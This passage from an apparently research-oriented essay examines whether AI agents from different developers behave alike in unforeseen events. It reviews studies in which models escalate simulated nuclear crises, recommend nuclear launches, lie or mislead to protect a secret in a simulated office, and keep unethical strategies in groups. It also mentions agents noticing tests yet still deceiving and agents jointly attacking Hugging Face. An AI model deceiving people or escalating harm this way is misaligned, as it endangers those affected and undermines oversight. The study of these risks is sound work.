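2. One event, such as an outage, a false news report or a newly exposed fault, reaches many agents at about the same time.
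3. The agents have no specific instruction that covers the event, so they fall back on their defaults.
4. They don't take into account that many other agents face the same choice.
5. Their actions add up, as sales of one share or requests to one server do.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger within a single organization, called monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses to the same inputs or scenarios. Extending this to agents from different companies depends mainly on the first premise. The second and fifth premises clearly hold in some cases. The fourth has some support, since models often failed to differ from one another even when researchers rewarded them for doing so.

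Unfamiliar situations could make models from different companies act more alike or less alike. Without a rule to follow, models may fall back on what they learned from overlapping text and similar post-training, which would make them act more alike. But if training didn't determine what to do in such cases, each model's choice may depend on chance details of its own training, and their behavior would differ more.

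It also matters whether the agents respond in the same direction, choose the same act, or choose the same act at the same time. Suppose 90% of pairs of agents respond in the same direction, half of those pairs choose the same act, and 20% of those do so within the same minute. Then only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9% of all pairs choose the same act within the same minute. Agreement on direction alone can still do harm when different acts have the same effect. For example, selling shares and withdrawing offers to buy them both push the price down.

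### Reasons to expect different behavior

Companies train their models with different rules and ideas of good conduct, and the businesses that deploy the models add their own instructions, tools and stored memories. But these differences make the models act less alike only if they affect the decision. For example, a bakery's agent and a law firm's agent have very different instructions, but perhaps neither set covers what to do when a payment system fails.

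Random sampling also makes agents differ, but it protects less against mass reactions than the agreement rate suggests. Suppose that after some event, each of a thousand agents independently has a 40% chance of cancelling its order with the same supplier. Two random agents then make the same choice only 52% of the time, close to the 50% minimum for two options. Yet about 400 agents cancel, give or take 15. If almost none would have cancelled on an ordinary day, the supplier still faces a surge of cancellations, though a smaller one than if every agent had cancelled.

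Another objection is that agreement on trivial choices, such as naming a tree, may not predict agreement on consequential ones, where models may weigh the reasons differently. The uniform moral verdicts and correlated trading decisions described earlier are closer to real decisions, but moral cases and share prices are familiar kinds of problem. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their trading results extend to other domains.

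### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 choices, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. The models were therefore much more alike in avoiding concessions than in how severe their chosen options were.

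| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Agreement between two different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% | 63% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% | 49% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | 86% |

The last column follows from the other three if we treat each game as an independent draw. Almost every model postured and almost none went to all-out war, but two different models agreed about half the time on whether to make strategic threats. The games varied in scenario and opponent, so models might agree more often in an identical crisis.

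GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of those without one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Only Gemini chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

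The models also differed in when they escalated. In a scenario about an alliance's credibility, a game between Claude and Gemini reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond posturing. If these models had advised different governments in the same crisis, they would not have escalated at the same pace.

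The models' refusal to concede is the strongest sign that they act alike, but the game may have caused it. The models played rival leaders in a contest for territory, and some instructions told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. No people played, so we don't know how many would have conceded in the same roles.

### One decision in four languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to one decision, which makes models easier to compare. Nine models from six companies advised a country competing with a non-nuclear rival for a resource. Each model read a description of nine rounds of rising pressure and recommended a move for the tenth and last round. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Touchent framed the task as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear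 strike.

The country was losing badly, level with its rival, or so far ahead that it would win without launching. Each model made each decision 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The published launch rates can be used to calculate how often two runs agreed on whether to launch.

| | Copies of one model, English | Different models, English | Copies of one model, Japanese | Different models, Japanese |
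|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 94% | 77% | 89% | 65% |
| Level | 88% | 62% | 91% | 50% |
| Winning | 84% | 50% | 91% | 45% |

Different models agreed most when launching was the only way to win. When the country would win either way, the rules of the game no longer favored one choice, and they agreed no more often than coin flips would. Much of the agreement in the first case therefore seems to come from a shared understanding of the game rather than a shared preference for launching.

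The average does not show that a large group of models acted alike. GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 come from five companies, and each launched in at least 68% of runs in every scenario and language. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when losing and in none otherwise. A customer who replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max would have gained no variety here, while switching to Claude Opus would have changed two of the three decisions.

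Touchent had no human players, told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and set the reasoning models to low effort. It also fixed when the models had to decide, so it can't show whether they would have launched in the same round if they could choose when to launch.

### Crisis exercises with human participants

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in the same situations. Groups of graduate students had played countries and organizations in four exercises, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. Six models from six companies received the same briefings and lists.

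The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does. Alpha was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 when the students' choices were added as a seventh participant. Because 15 of the 21 pairs among the seven participants consist of two models, an overall alpha of 0.39 implies an alpha of very roughly 0.34 between a model and the students. The models therefore agreed with one another slightly more than with the students.

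The comparison doesn't establish that the models were less diverse than people, because it included only one human choice for each decision. Two groups of students playing the same country might have agreed more often or less often than two models did.

The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Choosing at random from three to six options would match 17 to 33% of the time, so the models did about as well as chance in the second round. Agreement among the models also fell. One possible reason is that small differences in how models interpret events build up as a crisis develops. But agreement between models and students fell partly because the wildfire exercise, where it was highest, had no second round.

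All six models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. Severity increased most for Gemini and Claude, and less for ChatGPT. For economic actions, ChatGPT and Gemini favored coordination with allies, as the students did, while Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned toward sanctions and supply chain restrictions. Every participant had to act once per round, so the exercises can't show when the models would have acted on their own.

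### Workplace dilemmas

Military exercises are far from what most agents do. In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from mid-2025 or earlier in contrived workplace dilemmas. Taraz and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulated office where four employees let their agents divide up two tasks.

Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have each told a friend in private that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them. One of them must take the task that Bob is on. Their agents can read the private messages but have instructions not to reveal them. Another agent keeps asking them for reasons. Alice's and Carol's agents can lie or mislead, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in.

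Taraz and colleagues ran this ten times with each of seven open-weight models, using the same model for every agent in a run. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to get the task without Bob, so two random agents would agree on the goal 93% of the time. They agreed far less on the means. Among the 135, 41 made a false claim, 66 misled others without making one, and 28 did neither, so two random agents from this group would agree 37% of the time.

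The common goal is easy to explain, since the employee would want to be protected from a colleague who harassed her. People acting for a friend might well do the same, though the experiment had no human participants. The agreement still caused problems, because 54 of the 65 runs in which both agents wanted the same task ended with the work unassigned.

The models' methods did not divide by company. Two Moonshot AI models differed: Kimi K2.6 deceived less and revealed the secret more often, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, while Kimi K3 rarely revealed it but often misled, as did Claude Opus 5.

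A second version of the dilemma gave Alice's agent a ready-made excuse, a meeting that it could easily have moved. GPT-5.6 Sol used the excuse in eight of ten runs, although 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement in the first version. Kimi K3 deceived in every case in the first version but rarely used the excuse in the second. The second version also had stricter instructions about secrecy, which may partly explain GPT-5.6 Sol's change. Even so, two models that behave alike in one dilemma may behave differently in a closely related one.

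### Conflicts between written principles

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generating more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each reply favored each value.

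The study measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve models' ratings and counted 1.5 or more as high. Disagreement just reaches that level when six models give a rating of 2 and six give a 5. More than 70,000 requests, or about a quarter, produced substantial disagreement among most of the models. On these requests, Claude models tended to emphasize ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth.

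These company profiles cover only requests that Zhang and colleagues had selected because the models disagreed on them. They show how the models differ when they disagree, but not how often they would disagree on a random request. The requests were also meant to be hard, and many had been rewritten to push the models toward one side.

The results also bear on whether models act more or less alike when their rules don't settle a case. Zhang and colleagues checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. All five followed the rules for 76% of randomly chosen requests, but for only 18% of the requests on which the five disagreed strongly. All five broke the rules for 1.1% of the random requests and 5.1% of the strong-disagreement requests. When the researchers read examples, they found rules that contradicted each other or left room for interpretation.

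This suggests that gaps in the rules can make even one company's models diverge. Part of the pattern is automatic, because at least one reply is more likely to break a rule when replies vary more, but that doesn't explain why cases where all five did also increased. The three models that judged compliance agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

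The ratings measure only which value a reply favors, so two replies with the same rating could recommend different steps. Chat replies also have no timing to compare. All twelve models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### How deployment context changes a choice

Most of these experiments gave every model the same prompt. A few also varied the prompt in a controlled way, and the effect depended heavily on the model.

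In Touchent's level scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Two copies of it would agree 87% of the time if both worked in English, but only about half the time if each were equally likely to work in either language. GPT-5.2 launched in 100% of English runs and 93% of Japanese ones, so its copies would still agree 93% of the time with the same mix of languages. Varying the context can therefore make copies of one model much less likely to agree while having little effect on copies of another.

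The language in which a model reasons may matter more than the language of the request. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of Touchent's runs with an English prompt that didn't specify a language for analysis. It launched in 37% when told to do all its analysis in Japanese. When one added sentence told it to analyze in English, with no new facts about the crisis, it launched in 93%.

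Models can also act differently in groups than they do alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that single agents that encountered an unethical strategy in a task switched entirely to ethical alternatives. Agents in groups often kept the unethical strategy and added caveats, partly because they tended to accommodate one another's requests. A test of single agents could therefore miss how the same models act when deployed in teams.

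Context can also make agents more alike. Taraz and colleagues varied how strongly the instructions protected private information. With no such instruction, 71% of the agents revealed the refusal to work with Bob. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong one to 1%. Two agents picked at random would make the same choice about revealing it 59% of the time with no instruction or a moderate one, and 97% of the time with a strong one. If many businesses copied the same strong instruction from a template, their agents would behave alike on this point whichever of the seven models they used.

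### A decisive experiment

None of these experiments combines several companies' models, varied contexts and a proper human baseline. Real incidents have not provided such a comparison either. Many of OpenAI's agents acted together in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but they exchanged messages, so the incident does not test whether agents act alike without communicating.

A decisive experiment would need new situations without a right answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows one way to write many of them. It combines settings such as medicine and business with complications such as an irreversible choice or a shortage of resources, and generates one dilemma from each of 750 combinations. Researchers running the experiment would have to keep the situations unpublished until it was over, so that no developer could train on them.

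A test of this should have agents act rather than state opinions. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a scripted history leads an agent to one decision under time pressure. For example, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and must either act or wait for a person, with consequences either way. A program can read the decision from the agent's next step, so no judge has to interpret it. Each situation can also have a second version, in which added facts make one option better for everyone and explicitly permitted. If models from different companies agree in the original version, that would be evidence of a shared default, whereas agreement in the second would show only that they recognize a right answer.

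An experiment with only two options can't distinguish agents that take the same action from agents that take different actions in the same direction. A better design would offer perhaps eight actions, several of them in the same direction, and let each agent decide when to act. The researchers should measure time in simulation steps because models respond much faster than people.

People would receive the same briefings, options and time limits, without access to chatbots. One group would help choose the situations by showing which ones divide opinion, and a separate group would provide the baseline. If the same group did both, the researchers would select situations on which that group happened to disagree, making people look more diverse than they are.

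The central comparison would have four parts.

| | Same context | Different contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | A | B |
| Models from different companies | C | D |

The letters stand for agreement rates. The difference between A and C measures how much variety comes from using several companies' models, and the difference between A and B measures how much comes from context. D is closest to the real world, but only if the contexts come from actual businesses, differ in instructions, tools, memories and language, and were written without the test situation in mind.

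Each agent would first do routine work that also involves decisions with several acceptable options, and then face the unfamiliar event. Suppose D rises from 30% before the event to 55% after it, while agreement among people in equally varied contexts rises from 20% to 35%. The event raised agreement in both groups, but by 10 percentage points more among the models. Without the earlier measurement, the researchers would see only the final gap of 20 points and could not tell that half of it existed before the event. The number of options should be the same before and after the event, because fewer options make agreement by chance more likely.

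In half of the runs, researchers could tell the agents that many other agents face the same event. If agreement fell sharply in those runs, a simple warning might prevent much of the crowding. The agents should otherwise have no sign that they are in a test. Taraz and colleagues found that even in their simulated office, some models showed considerable awareness of being tested, but they still deceived.

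Because pairs that share a model are not independent, the researchers should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole companies and whole situations.

If D after the event were no higher than the human figure, the first premise would be false for ordinary deployments, even if models given identical prompts agreed closely. If D stayed well above the human figure, buying models from several companies would not be enough to prevent synchronized behavior. The researchers should also weight the models by how widely businesses use them.
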